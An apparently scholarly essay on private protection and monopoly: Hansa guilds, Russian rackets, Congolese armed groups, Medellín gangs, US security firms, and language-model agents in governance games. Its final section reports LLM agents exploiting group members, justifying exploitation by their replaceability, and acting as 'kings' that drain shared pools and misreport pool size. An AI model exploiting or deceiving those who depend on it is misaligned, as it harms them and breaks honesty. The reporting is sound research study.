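In 1356 the first general assembly of the Hansa towns, the Diet, took control of the Kontor in Bruges. Two years later it announced that any town or merchant who broke the new embargo would be excluded from the Hansa for ever. Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which did not belong to the Hansa, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused.

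Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, point out that merchants from some Hansa towns also smuggled goods into Bruges. The embargo succeeded despite the smuggling, apparently because the city needed what the Germans supplied. According to museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, grain grew scarcer in Bruges before the Flemings gave in. Norway had also depended on German grain.

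An embargo is much weaker if other merchants can take over the trade. When the merchants of Pisa boycotted Sicily in 1137 because its ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. Around 1050, a ruler of Sicily had doubled the tariff on a group of Jewish traders, who sent their goods to Tunisia instead. He gave way after a year, although these traders had no formal guild. A group's share of trade, and how easily the ruler can replace the group, may therefore matter as much as how it is organised.

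How much the ruler values future income also matters. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa imposed the embargo later applied to Tommaso Gentile. In 1344 the ruler promised to repay the merchants, but after they returned, robbers killed many of them and took goods worth 200,000 lire. If a ruler expects to lose power soon and values next year's income at only a tenth of this year's, the departure of all 100 merchants in the example costs him just 111, so he would do better to cheat them all for 500.

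### Safety or monopoly?

Ogilvie thinks guilds existed mainly to enrich their members through monopolies, and that rulers enforced these monopolies in return for a share of the profits. One of her arguments is that trade was often safe without guilds. In 1148 the ruler of Champagne, in what is now France, said that attacks on merchants threatened to ruin his fairs. He and his successors backed their guarantees of safety with highway police, diplomatic penalties and military force, and protected everyone who came. Merchants outside guilds easily obtained guarantees from other rulers too. According to Ogilvie, the most successful trading centres, including Bruges, protected all merchants rather than only the members of favoured guilds.

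Bruges is also Greif's main example, so the two disagree about why the city protected merchants as well as which merchants it protected. Greif argues that Bruges respected the rights of merchants who could retaliate together, and neglected those of the Germans until they could do so. The Champagne fairs fit his account less well, because a ruler there feared that merchants would stay away even though no guild seems to have threatened a boycott.

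Guilds could also make trade more dangerous. In 1162 about a thousand members of the Pisan guild in Constantinople attacked the 300 members of the Genoese guild. They fought for two days and looted goods worth 30,000 bezants (gold coins). Greif cites this attack as evidence that merchants needed protection. Dessí and Ogilvie use such attacks to argue that rivalry between guilds caused much of the insecurity that guilds supposedly cured. A guild can make its own members safer while endangering everyone else, so records of members' safety alone would overstate how much guilds improved security.

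Dessí and Ogilvie also object that most merchant guilds traded only locally and had no foreign ruler to restrain. von der Fehr and Harbord reply that the 1994 model concerns only guilds that traded over long distances. The reply is fair, but it means the model cannot explain why merchant guilds in general arose.

Dessí and Ogilvie instead explain merchant guilds as a way of collecting taxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that local trade is equally likely to yield 60 or 100 in tax each year, and the ruler does not know which. In a year that yields 100, a tax collector can report 60 and keep the other 40. Few collectors were rich enough to pay the ruler in advance for this opportunity. A guild could pool its members' money and promise him a fixed 80 every year. The ruler then gets 20 more than the collector would hand over, and in return he lets the guild exclude competitors.

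Greif asks why powerful rulers encouraged foreigners to form guilds if guilds only shifted profits from rulers to merchants. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that a local guild could become too strong, and a ruler might then welcome foreign guilds as a counterweight. The foreign guilds might also lend him money for his wars.

Trade often grew after rulers made concessions. In 1286, Catalan trade with Sicily expanded within months of the Catalans obtaining privileges and the right to have a consul there. But such privileges often combined guarantees of safety with lower taxes and other benefits, so the growth does not show which mattered. Genoa's treaty of 1161 with the ruler of North Africa is better evidence of the effect of safety. Genoese trade there had never exceeded 500 lire a year before the treaty, and it rose to 1,057 afterwards, although the treaty reduced customs duties only slightly.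 This suggests that merchants valued safety, but not that they needed a guild to get it, since Greif attributes the treaty's success to a political alliance between Genoa and the ruler.

Even the guilds' monopolies are consistent with both views. Ogilvie sees them as the purpose of guilds, while Greif sees them as giving members something to lose if they broke an embargo. Von der Fehr and Harbord partly reconcile the two. A guild that can limit trade could use that power to punish a dishonest ruler. It could also bargain with an honest one, because it would usually want less trade than the ruler does and could agree to expand it in return for lower taxes.

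### Rivalry between cities

A third explanation is that cities competed for merchants. Gelderblom (2014) argues in *Thinking about Cities of Commerce* that Bruges, Antwerp and Amsterdam opened their markets to more and more people because each feared losing trade to a rival. The jeweller Hans Thijs, for example, moved from Antwerp to Amsterdam, then to Elbing and Danzig, and then back to Amsterdam. Merchants could influence a city without leaving it if the magistrates believed they might leave.

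Gelderblom thinks that magistrates cared whether one more merchant came or went, whereas in the 1994 model the last merchant is worth almost nothing to the ruler. One merchant could matter more if others followed him, or if his move helped a rival city attract the rest of the trade. Greif leaves competition between cities out of his model because merchants came to a trading centre to meet merchants from other regions, so one group could not easily move for good unless the others moved too. Greif's argument seems stronger for a period with one great market, and Gelderblom's for a period with several. Unlike the customers of Friedman's agencies, the merchants had to move to change protectors.

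### Why the Hansa stayed loose while states grew

The Hansa never became a state, although it could starve a country into submission. The website History of the Germans explains that the Hansa's towns, apart from Lübeck and Dortmund, were formally subject to territorial lords. They could not form a true league of cities like those of northern Italy, and were not supposed to conduct foreign policy against their own lords, though they sometimes did. An embargo also gave them less need to merge than an army would have, because it required only an agreement to stop trading and a way to punish towns that broke it. The large Italian cities could each threaten an embargo alone, so they had even less reason to unite.

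Towns within the Hansa also had different interests. Cologne opposed the Hansa's naval war of 1470 to 1474 against England, and the other towns temporarily excluded it. The treaty that ended the war restored the Hansa's privileges in London. The towns therefore resembled a cartel of customers. They remained independent but could coordinate boycotts and expel members, and they occasionally used force.

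Like the cartels of protectors that Cowen feared, the Hansa used its power against newcomers. After 1370 it had exclusive rights over the fairs at Skåne, in southern Sweden. According to Ogilvie, fewer English and Dutch merchants then came, and the fairs shrank. After 1440 Norway's crown began to reduce the Hansa's privileges in Bergen, merchants arrived from Holland, and trade grew. Greif accepts that the Hansa crushed competitors whether or not they were more efficient, and that some guilds that had helped trade expand later held it back. He thinks disputes after 1360 were mostly about privileges, because the Hansa's security was no longer in doubt. His view of the later period is therefore close to Ogilvie's, and they disagree mainly about the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries.

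Rulers were also consolidating, and Greif describes how the larger states took over the work of guilds. English kings, for example, made agreements and enforced embargoes for English merchants who dealt with the Hansa. A king could threaten another ruler in ways that a guild could not, so his merchants had less need to organise.

Larger authorities also began to supervise the cities. The Council of Flanders, a princely court set up in 1386, could judge disputes over foreign merchants' privileges (Dumolyn and Lambert 2014, *Cities of Commerce, Cities of Constraints*). Fieremans, in *Law, Leverage and Litigation in Late Medieval Bruges*, finds that the princely courts rarely took cases away from Bruges, but that its aldermen worried about appeals. Gelderblom replies to Dumolyn and Lambert that princes needed the ports' taxes and relied on town magistrates who understood trade. A merchant whom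 Bruges had wronged could now appeal to the prince, a stronger protector than the city, but the prince had his own reasons to favour whoever paid him.

From about 1500, merchant guilds declined in England and the Low Countries. Amsterdam banned them. Ogilvie reports that only 38% of a sample of 850 merchants in late seventeenth-century London had joined one of the city's guild companies. Summarising work by Gelderblom and the historian Regina Grafe, collective-action.info's *Merchant guilds* attributes the decline to merchants' better legal position, which allowed them to trade more cheaply on their own.

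Many guilds elsewhere lasted much longer. Spain's merchant guilds kept their monopoly on trade with Latin America until 1778, and legal trade with several colonies expanded hugely when they lost it. If guilds had existed only to protect merchants, they should have disappeared once states did this better. Their survival where governments continued to enforce their monopolies supports Ogilvie, at least for these later centuries.

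Guilds could restrain a ruler, but they did not stop rulers from absorbing one another. This partly supports Konrad and Skaperdas's pessimism about self-government, since most merchants eventually relied on large states. But there were several large states, so merchants could still move to another if one treated them badly.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Greif's and Ogilvie's views imply different patterns in records of robberies, cargoes and prices. Suppose historians could list every known attack on a foreign merchant, every confiscation and the number of visiting merchants for each port and year. If Greif is right, the Germans in Bruges should have suffered fewer losses per visit after 1307, and their losses should have fallen more than those of unorganised merchants in the same city. If Ogilvie is right, safety should have improved for both groups at about the same time,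 whenever the city or the prince improved policing.

Trade and prices provide a second test. A guild that made trade safer should have increased the quantity of goods traded and narrowed the gap between their prices at home and abroad. A guild that mainly excluded competitors should have reduced the number of traders and widened that gap. The total value of trade would be a poor measure because a monopoly can raise prices while reducing quantities.

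Historians have already listed violent incidents against foreign merchants in the Low Countries between 1250 and 1650, and the Hansa's collective actions in Bruges between 1250 and 1500. For fourteenth-century England, *Murder in the Marketplace* uses coroners' accounts to measure how closely killings clustered around markets, and finds that many grew out of business disputes. Counts of visiting merchants are probably harder to find, but they are needed because robberies could also fall if frightened merchants stayed at home.

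Even good figures could mislead, because rulers who granted rights to guilds may already have been trying to attract trade. The most useful evidence would come from guilds that lost either their power to enforce embargoes or their monopoly, but not both, for reasons unconnected with the port, such as a civil war in their members' home towns. An increase in attacks after the threat of an embargo disappeared, with little change in prices, would favour Greif. If attacks stayed the same and prices fell when a monopoly ended, that would favour Ogilvie.

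## Do the patterns hold in other protection markets?

Iceland, Sicily, Somalia and the merchant guilds are well known partly because of what happened to them. Iceland's dozens of chieftains gave way to a few warring lords and then to a king, and people wrote sagas about it. If chieftains elsewhere had kept to their own districts for three centuries, we might never have heard of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 regions once had private protectors. One protector took over in 20 of them, and the protectors stayed separate in the other 80. If chroniclers recorded 15 of the 20 takeovers but only 5 of the 80 uneventful regions, a historian would know of 20 cases, and three quarters of them would have ended in a takeover, compared with one fifth of all the regions.

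Surviving records can also mislead. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, notes that states produced the first statistics, while many armed groups that might have become states disappeared. The groups that became states therefore left better records. Records of criminal protectors have a different bias. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024), in *Gang rule*, point out that most information about such groups comes from trials and police investigations, as it does for the Sicilian and New York mafias. We therefore know most about protectors whom a state was prosecuting, and prosecution may have helped keep them small.

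One remedy is to study many protectors at once, including obscure ones. Researchers have done this in eastern Congo and in Medellín, Colombia. Russia in the 1990s is itself a famous case, but surveys of ordinary firms there make it easier to see what customers did. The United States has many private guard firms to compare, though they work under very different conditions.

### Russia: gangs, security firms and the state

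Protection rackets became common in Russia in 1987–88, when economic reforms first allowed small private businesses. The police generally did not think these businesses deserved protection, and many owners had made their money illegally and avoided the police. Volkov (1998), in *Who Is Strong When the State Is Weak*, describes three kinds of "roof", Russian slang for a protector: criminal gangs, police and security officers who sold protection on the side, and, after a law of March 1992, licensed security firms. Varese, in *The Russian Mafia*, also includes ethnic crime groups and Cossacks among the suppliers.

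A gang usually charged 20–30% of a client's profits and kept half of any debt it recovered. Before two companies signed a contract, their protectors, or "roofs," would meet, check each other's reputation and firepower, and guarantee the deal. If one company broke the contract, the roofs met again and often settled peacefully, because a long fight would damage the businesses that paid them both. Friedman expected agencies to bargain for the same reason. But these roofs had no neutral arbitrator, so a client needed a roof that the other side feared.

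Small gangs could benefit from that fear by using an established gang's name. In 1991 a St Petersburg gang leader called Malyshev brought together many small crews under his name, and they paid him a share of their profits to use it. Another group paid a young man $500 for killing an airport manager and let him introduce himself as a member, which was worth much more to him than the cash. According to Volkov, a crew without permission to use an established name had little success, and its members usually ended up dead or in prison. Renting a name gave a crew some of the advantages of size without a full merger, and the practice kept newcomers out.

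These arrangements did not keep the peace for long. *Threats to Property Rights in Russia* (Gans-Morse 2012), drawing on Volkov's later book, describes how stronger gangs violently drove out weaker ones. The number of gangs peaked in 1995. By 1998, according to press reports that Skaperdas cites, businesses could more easily predict which local boss they had to pay.

The licensed security firms grew at the same time. By the end of 1997 there were 10,200 of them, with an average of 14 employees each. About half of the senior staff at the large firms had come from the KGB or its successor, and the rest from the Interior Ministry and army intelligence. They charged 15–40% to recover a debt, less than the gangs did, and were more likely to threaten a debtor with embarrassing information than with violence. Surveys of small businesses suggest that the gangs lost most of their customers.

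| Survey | Small businesses reporting contact with a racket |
|---|---|
| 1996, shops in three cities | Over 40% in the previous six months |
| 1998, shops in the same three cities | Under 25% |
| 2010, small businesses in eight cities | Under 8% in the previous three years |

Firms that suffered most from gangs may have closed before the later surveys, which would exaggerate the improvement. But Gans-Morse thinks the improvement is too large for these closures to explain. Murders of businesspeople in Russia's central district also fell, from 217 in 1997 to 33 in 2005.

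By 2010 most firms did not turn to security firms to settle disputes either. Gans-Morse asked 301 firms to rate from 1 to 7 how likely a firm like theirs would be to use various methods if a competitor tried to take one of its assets. Using lawyers out of court scored 6.0 and suing scored 5.7, while hiring a security firm scored 2.2 and turning to a racket scored 1.9. The number of security firms had risen to about 30,000 by then, but they mostly guarded buildings and goods.

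The state had therefore absorbed the market, even though the number of firms selling protection had grown. Cowen counts protectors by the number of bodies that can give a final ruling, and this method fits Russia well. In 1993 Russia had about 5,000 security firms, and many gangs and firms enforced their own decisions. By 2010 it had six times as many firms, but they needed licences from the Interior Ministry, and businesses took their disputes to the state's courts.

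Russian businesses still faced extortion. Gans-Morse found that officials had replaced gangsters as the main threat to property. These officials, who were racketeers by Tilly's test, seized companies' assets, imposed illegal fines and arrested businesspeople, sometimes on behalf of a competitor who had paid them.

Both force and customers' choices seem to have contributed to this outcome. Stronger gangs removed weaker ones, as Lane and Tilly would expect, and businesses later moved to cheaper and less violent ways of settling disputes. The surveys of shops begin in 1996, after the number of gangs had peaked, so they cannot show whether customers left weaker gangs before those gangs lost their fights.

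The quality of the state also mattered. Volkov thinks predatory taxes and poor courts made it cheaper for many businesses to pay a private enforcer than to operate legally. In *Rackets, Regulation and the Rule of Law*, Frye and Zhuravskaya found that shops facing heavier regulation were more likely to have contact with rackets, though this does not prove that regulation caused the contact.

In 1994 Varese compared Russia with Sicily because both had a sudden growth in private property, a state that protected it badly, and many unemployed men with experience of violence. Volkov accepted much of the comparison but stressed that Sicily's protectors arose while the Italian state was still forming, whereas Russia's arose as a very powerful state declined. He thought the security firms might become independent powers, but that their close ties to the state could also help it regain control. The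 second outcome was much closer to what happened, and those ties may help explain why Russia's market ended so much sooner than Sicily's.

### Eastern Congo: when an armed group settles in a village

In the 1990s the Congolese government lost direct control of large parts of the east, where many armed groups and army units began to tax people illegally. Sánchez de la Sierra sent researchers to 650 locations with different mineral resources to reconstruct, year by year since 1995, which armed groups had been there and what they had done. He compared what happened in these places when world mineral prices changed. Events in one village hardly affect world prices, so a group's arrival cannot have caused a price rise.

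The price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram in 2000, when buyers expected Sony's PlayStation 2 to increase demand, then collapsed at the end of the year. Suppose, with invented quantities, that a mine yields 20 kilograms a week, that an armed group can take a tenth as tax, and that holding the mine costs $1,000 a week. At the old price the tax brings in $180, so the group does better to raid the mine occasionally or stay away. At the new price it brings in $1,180, so the group can profit by settling there.

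Armed groups settled at coltan mines when the price rose, mostly at mines near airports, from which traders could fly the ore out. They kept rivals away, protected the mines and taxed the output. A miner can hide a day's find of gold in his pocket, so when the gold price rose sharply, especially after 2006, groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money. They sold work permits, taxed each adult and charged people for selling food in the market. Taxing villages required more administration, including courts.

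One of these groups, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in September 2017. Its 2,377 fighters and administrators carried out a census in each village and collected a monthly tax from 38,480 adults. The group also charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the government's. This suggests some businesses could choose whom to pay, although most villagers presumably could not.

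The most common outcome in these villages was a local monopoly. A few groups, such as the NDC-R, consolidated many villages under one protector, but eastern Congo as a whole still had many armed groups. Customers' choices seem to have had little to do with who settled where. The findings support Olson's view that an armed group settles when it can profit from regular taxation, but add the condition that the group must be able to find something to tax.

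Olson's claim that people benefit from a stationary bandit holds only in part. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by what households owned, how many people married and whether people moved in or out. Villages did better with a settled protector from a popular militia or the Congolese army, but not with one from outside the region's population. Both the protector's wish for future income and his ties to the people he taxed therefore seem to have mattered.

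The follow-up study, *On the Ends of the State* by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, tests how much security of tenure matters. It examines villages that armed groups had taxed, administered and protected until 2009, when an international military operation made it impossible for them to keep collecting taxes. The same groups then turned to violent looting. This strongly supports Olson, because the groups and the villages stayed the same and only the prospect of future income had gone. It also means that attacking a protector can hurt his customers if the attackers do not take over his role.

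Some of the difference between the coltan and gold results may come from the kind of group rather than the mineral, since independent militias were more common during the coltan boom and army units were more common when the gold price rose. An earlier version, *On the Origins of States*, describes how surveyors worked with village elders and households, whose memories of events many years before were probably imperfect. The price changes explain why a protector came to a particular village, but not whether protectors would eventually merge across the region.

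### Medellín: 350 gangs and about 18 coordinators

Medellín has a working government, ample tax revenue and about as many police officers per person as Los Angeles. Yet Blattman and colleagues found more than 350 street gangs, called *combos*, spread across nearly all its poor and middle-income neighbourhoods. A typical combo has 15 to 40 paid members and a territory of a few blocks. Many have lasted for decades, and most people nearby know where the borders are.

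The combos sit below 17 to 19 larger criminal groups called *razones*, about one for every 19 combos. A razón sells drugs wholesale to its combos, helps them in wars, and coordinates prices and disputes with neighbouring gangs. But most combos choose their own leaders and keep their own profits. Medellín therefore has local monopolies linked by a cartel, somewhat like the Sicilian families under their Commission but with many coordinators instead of one. This system dates from the early 2000s, after Escobar's death, when the razones shifted from exporting cocaine to selling drugs locally.

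The researchers interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, and in 2019 they surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. Respondents said that the state responded to disputes and disorder somewhat more often than the combo, but in 31% of neighbourhoods the combo responded more. Combos were also easier to reach and arrived faster. The median business that paid the combo gave about $2 a week, or 3% of its profits, far less than the Russian gangs' usual share. About half of those surveyed expected threats or violence against anyone who refused to pay.

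Several leaders said they kept fees low because protection was not their main business. Drug sales earned them much more, and order on the streets gave the police fewer reasons to visit. They also believed that well-protected neighbours would not inform on them. If so, more policing could make a gang work harder to keep order.

To test this, Blattman and colleagues used the 1987 redrawing of the city's district borders. Two neighbouring blocks might both have used a police station and municipal offices 1,000 metres away, until a new border between them assigned one block to offices 400 metres further away. Over the next decades the city almost tripled its police per person, so the block nearer to its offices was likely to benefit more.

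By 2019, residents of blocks 400 metres closer found the state about 12% more accessible and reported 23% more protection and dispute settlement by the combo. The increase in the combo's services seems to have come mainly from areas near profitable drug markets, with no sign of it where drug profits were low. In a field experiment included in an earlier version of the study by Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, the city increased its own services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, but this did not reduce gang rule either.

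These results weaken the view that private protectors simply provide what the state does not. In Russia, better courts took over a service that gangs had sold for a large share of profits. In Medellín, collecting fees and providing protection occupy only about 10–20% of a combo's staff, and the city cannot replace the income from drugs. This may be why a stronger state coincided with fewer gangs in Russia but not in Medellín.

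The leaders' claims about loyalty were less convincing. In neighbourhoods with large drug markets, residents nearer to the state's offices had a lower opinion of the combo, even though it did more for them. The leaders who talked had volunteered to do so, and some hoped for negotiations with the government, so they had reasons to present themselves as useful.

Medellín fits Cowen's prediction that separate protectors would collude. The combos can draw on a razón for weapons, allies and supplies, which may remove much of the reason to merge, just as a rented name did for small crews in St Petersburg. But the researchers did not test why the combos stay separate, and the police are probably part of the reason. Leaders told the researchers that they avoid murders and gang wars because these bring in specialised police units, which are harder to bribe or frighten. If there were no police, the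 cartel might not keep the peace.

### Guards in the United States

Nozick thought that protection tends toward monopoly without government intervention. The economist Meehan (2017), in *Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?*, tried to test this on American security firms. *The Occupations of Regulators Influence Occupational Regulation* describes how the rules for guards and their employers differ greatly from state to state. Meehan reasoned that if size is a natural advantage in protection, the states with the lightest rules should have the fewest and largest firms. Meehan reports instead that firms are fewer and larger where the rules are stricter.

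Licensing can produce this pattern if it costs a small firm as much as a large one. If meeting a state's rules cost a hypothetical $20,000 a year, a firm with ten guards would pay $2,000 per guard, while a firm with 500 would pay $40. Archbridge Institute's *Barriers to Mobility* (2017) cites research in which stricter licensing of guards limited the number of firms that entered the business. If so, licensing would keep out newcomers, much as Long thought the fixed number of chieftaincies did in Iceland.

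The same pattern appears in trades that don't involve force. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, which covers 38 occupations and 15 million American establishments, links licensing to fewer establishments per person and more employees in each. Meehan's pattern may be a general effect of licensing. It could also hide economies of scale that matter less than the licensing rules.

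A more basic problem is that American guards do not fight one another. If a client of a five-guard firm has a claim against a client of a firm with 5,000 guards, he goes to court, and the police enforce the judgment whichever client loses. He has no reason to switch to the larger firm for safety. In Nozick's argument, people leave a weak agency because a stronger one can defeat it, and the courts have removed that danger even in states that hardly regulate guards.

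Meehan's result is more relevant to Friedman, who thought enforcing rights requires much smaller organisations than fighting wars does. It suggests that patrolling and guarding do not by themselves lead to a monopoly, provided someone else settles disputes. Russian security firms in the 1990s were closer to Nozick's agencies, because their clients could not rely on the courts. Most were small too, but their number of employees is a poor measure of their strength, since a firm with 14 employees might be able to call on former colleagues in the police or the KGB's successor.

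## What AI agents do when they can choose a protector

Researchers can rerun a game between AI agents and change one rule at a time, whereas they can't rerun Icelandic history without the tithe. Each agent in these games is a language model that reads a description of its situation and replies with its next move. In several recent games, agents could submit to a ruler, join a group or elect a manager. Whether all the agents ended up under one ruler depended heavily on whether the rules let them leave.

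### Nine agents and one ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to an absolute ruler. Their nine agents ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Each started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent could farm, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. The victim could fight back or concede. If the victim conceded, the robber could take whatever it liked from then on, and was supposed to protect the victim from everyone else.

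All four runs with the standard settings ended with every agent under the same ruler, in one case on day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery attempts fell from 39% of all actions before there was a single ruler to under 4% afterwards.

The rules strongly favoured this result. Submission was permanent, so a subordinate could never leave for another protector. If its ruler submitted to another robber, all the ruler's subordinates passed to that robber too. Each submission therefore reduced the number of independent agents by one, and that number could never rise. After eight submissions, only one of the nine agents was still independent, whoever had submitted to whom. An Icelandic chieftain could also hand over his followers, but they could then look for another chieftain.

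Military strength had little effect on the outcome. An agent stronger than about five in six of the others would beat an average agent only 55% of the time, and subordinates added nothing to their ruler's chance of winning. The game therefore had none of the economies of scale in violence that Lane relied on. Some of the later peace came from the rules, which did not let subordinates resist their ruler.

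A single ruler was still not inevitable. Agents with the shortest memory took more than 90 days on average to come under one, if they did at all. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely replies, the agents only robbed and fought back, which delayed or prevented a single ruler.

### Thirty agents with a way out

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies groups that agents can leave. An agent on its own pays a fee of 1 per round. A group pays the same fee in total and splits it equally, so each member pays less in a larger group. One member, the centre, makes the group's decisions. Each of the others, called delegates, loses another 0.6 for giving up control. The centre can also exploit any delegate, taking 0.4 from it per round.

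| Members, including the centre | Delegate's cost per round | Delegate's cost if exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.03 |

An agent on its own pays 1, so joining a group of three or more is worthwhile if the centre is honest. Even in a group of 30, an exploited delegate would be better off alone.

Membership stays fixed for five rounds. Exploited delegates must then leave their centre. The centres decide whether to carry on, the other delegates decide whether to stay, and free agents can volunteer to become a new centre. The program picks one volunteer at random, and the remaining free agents join a centre or stay alone. An agent that has left a centre cannot return to it immediately.

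### How large a group can be before one departure stops mattering

The paper also calculates when the fear of losing one member is enough to keep a centre honest. The logic resembles the guild model, in which a ruler with 100 merchants hardly misses the hundredth. If one of m members leaves, the centre's share of the group's fee κ rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/[m(m − 1)]. This increase shrinks quickly as the group grows. A centre has no reason to exploit a member as long as

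m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / [d(1 − δ^L)]

Here d is the centre's gain per round from exploiting one delegate, L is the number of rounds for which membership stays fixed, and δ is the probability that the game continues after each round. An exploited delegate notices and leaves at the end of the L rounds with probability α.

The condition requires the expected cost of a delegate's departure to be at least as large as the gain from exploiting that delegate. Exploiting one delegate for L rounds brings in d(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). The expected cost of the departure is αδ^L/(1 − δ) times the increase in the centre's share of the fee.

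When α = 0.8, κ = 10, δ = 0.9 and d = 1, and membership stays fixed for one round, the right-hand side is 72 (9 × 8), so the largest group with an honest centre has nine members. In that group, the centre gains 1 by exploiting a member. If the member leaves, the centre's share of the fee rises from 1.11 to 1.25 per round. The expected cost of this increase over the rest of the game is also 1.

If membership stays fixed for five rounds, the right-hand side drops to about 11.5. The limit is now three members, because 3 × 2 = 6 is below 11.5 and 4 × 3 = 12 is above it. In a group of nine, the centre would gain about 4.1 from five rounds of exploitation and lose only about 0.66 from the departure.

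These limits assume that nobody takes the departed member's place. If membership again stays fixed for one round, but a newcomer fills the gap one round after the departure, the expected loss from exploiting a member of the group of nine falls from 1 to 0.1. The largest group with an honest centre shrinks from nine members to three. A protector that attracts newcomers easily therefore loses little when one member leaves, unless the newcomers learn why that member left.

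### What the thirty agents did

The formula's limit is seven members at the costs used in the experiment. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten games of 20 periods, each with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. Five games began with one centre in charge of all 30 agents, and the other five began with every agent independent.

In all five games that began with a group of 30, that group broke up. At least two groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but no arrangement lasted. Agents moved into larger groups to save on the fee, and some groups grew to 14. Centres then exploited their members, the victims left, and new groups formed around old or new centres.

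The members gained little from this. In the games that began with independent agents, centres took 91.9% of what the agents saved by forming groups. In the games that began with a single centre, centres took 104.4%, so the delegates collectively did slightly worse than if they had stayed alone. Exploitation was also more common in those games even after the first period, affecting 52.9% of delegates' rounds compared with 42.2%. With only five games of each kind, this difference is suggestive at most.

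Exit thus kept authority divided but did not make the centres honest, though Friedman expected it to do both. Centres could hope to replace the members they lost, and some gave this as a reason for exploiting them. The experiment does not show whether agents would choose to leave an abusive centre, because the rules forced every exploited delegate to leave.

The researchers then showed GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the 1,988 situations in which a Luna centre had decided whether to exploit someone new. Sol chose exploitation in 41.80% of them, compared with 31.79% for Luna. Where only Sol chose exploitation, its written explanations mostly stressed that other agents would replace those who left, while Luna's stressed the higher fees. These explanations may not be the real causes of the choices. But replacements often did arrive, so Sol may have judged the game more accurately. If so, the risk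 of others leaving could do less to restrain more capable agents. Sol's answers did not affect the games, so we do not know how a population of Sol agents would have behaved.

Contrary to the formula, Luna must have exploited most often in pairs, where losing a member does the centre the most harm, because its overall exploitation rate is higher than its rate in groups of three to seven (20.76%) and in larger groups (28.00%). A delegate in a pair pays more than an agent on its own, so the centre presumably expected to lose the delegate anyway.

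### Rulers whom nobody can leave

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah 2026), the agents cannot leave. The game adapts a 2011 experiment with human players. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and each can take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. In one version, three agents move first and the fourth, the king, may then take everything left.

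A king has good reason to hold back, as Olson's stationary bandit does. If all four agents take $15 each, the pool refills and the king earns 20 every round. If the king takes the remaining $75 in the first round, it earns 25 and the game ends. A king that holds back for 11 rounds and takes everything left in the twelfth earns 245.

Most kings did not restrain themselves. The table shows the average drop, across eleven models, in the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds, compared with games between four equal agents.

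| Powers of the dominant agent | Fall in the share of games that lasted |
|---|---|
| Moves last, with the usual $30 limit | 34.5% |
| Moves last, with no limit | 72.7% |
| Also tells the others how large the pool is, truthfully or not | 87.3% |

The models differed greatly. GPT-4o as king took an average of $17.40 in the first round, close to the $18.16 that human kings had taken, while GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. In the surviving games that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then a large share, much as Olson would expect of a bandit about to lose his territory. All six models that Borah examined chose the patient strategy at least 92% of the time in a separate test, so the others did not fail because they couldn't do the arithmetic. Kings were not always to blame, since o4-mini's subordinates left an average of only $3 in the first round.

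Votes did not restrain rulers much either. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents play a game in which they pay into a common fund and elect a manager who can fine or reward them. Groups made up of one model kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48. Challengers split the opposing votes, so the sitting manager usually won. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot leave the game.

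The paper also credits the manager with making Grok 3 cooperate, because the share of rounds in which it contributed rose from 16% to 100%. But agents in the games with a manager could also talk to one another, and talking alone had raised Grok's rate to 95%. Mixed groups offer a fairer comparison because their agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. Removing the manager lowered contributions by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that included the model Qwen, and hardly at all in the group without it. A manager therefore seems to help mainly when a group contains a persistent free-rider.

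AI agents do not always choose to have an enforcer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose whether to join an institution that punished free-riders. Some models joined almost unanimously, while others left as their contributions fell. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down.

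### What such games can show

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of kings, rebels and social contracts, so agents may repeat these stories instead of responding to the game. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 99,952 mentions of governance among 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but left open whether the agents were really coordinating. The risk of repeating human stories is greater in *MASS* (Liu and Xiong, 2026), whose simulated agents start with memories based on records of human behaviour and follow a planned path.

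Borah checked this by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters for two models, and the results hardly changed. *The Delegation Dilemma* also uses neutral wording in its instructions, calling exploitation "alternative treatment". Loaded words are therefore less likely to have caused the results, though a model might still recognise a textbook game from its payoffs. A stronger test would use a story that conflicts with the incentives, such as a kingdom in which small groups earn more.

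Small changes in design can also overturn a result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a simulation in which agents came to share a belief in fake news, and the effect largely disappeared when the instructions were less restrictive. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that claims should be no stronger than robustness checks can support. The most important check for *Artificial Leviathan* would be to let subordinates leave their ruler, which Dai and colleagues did not try.

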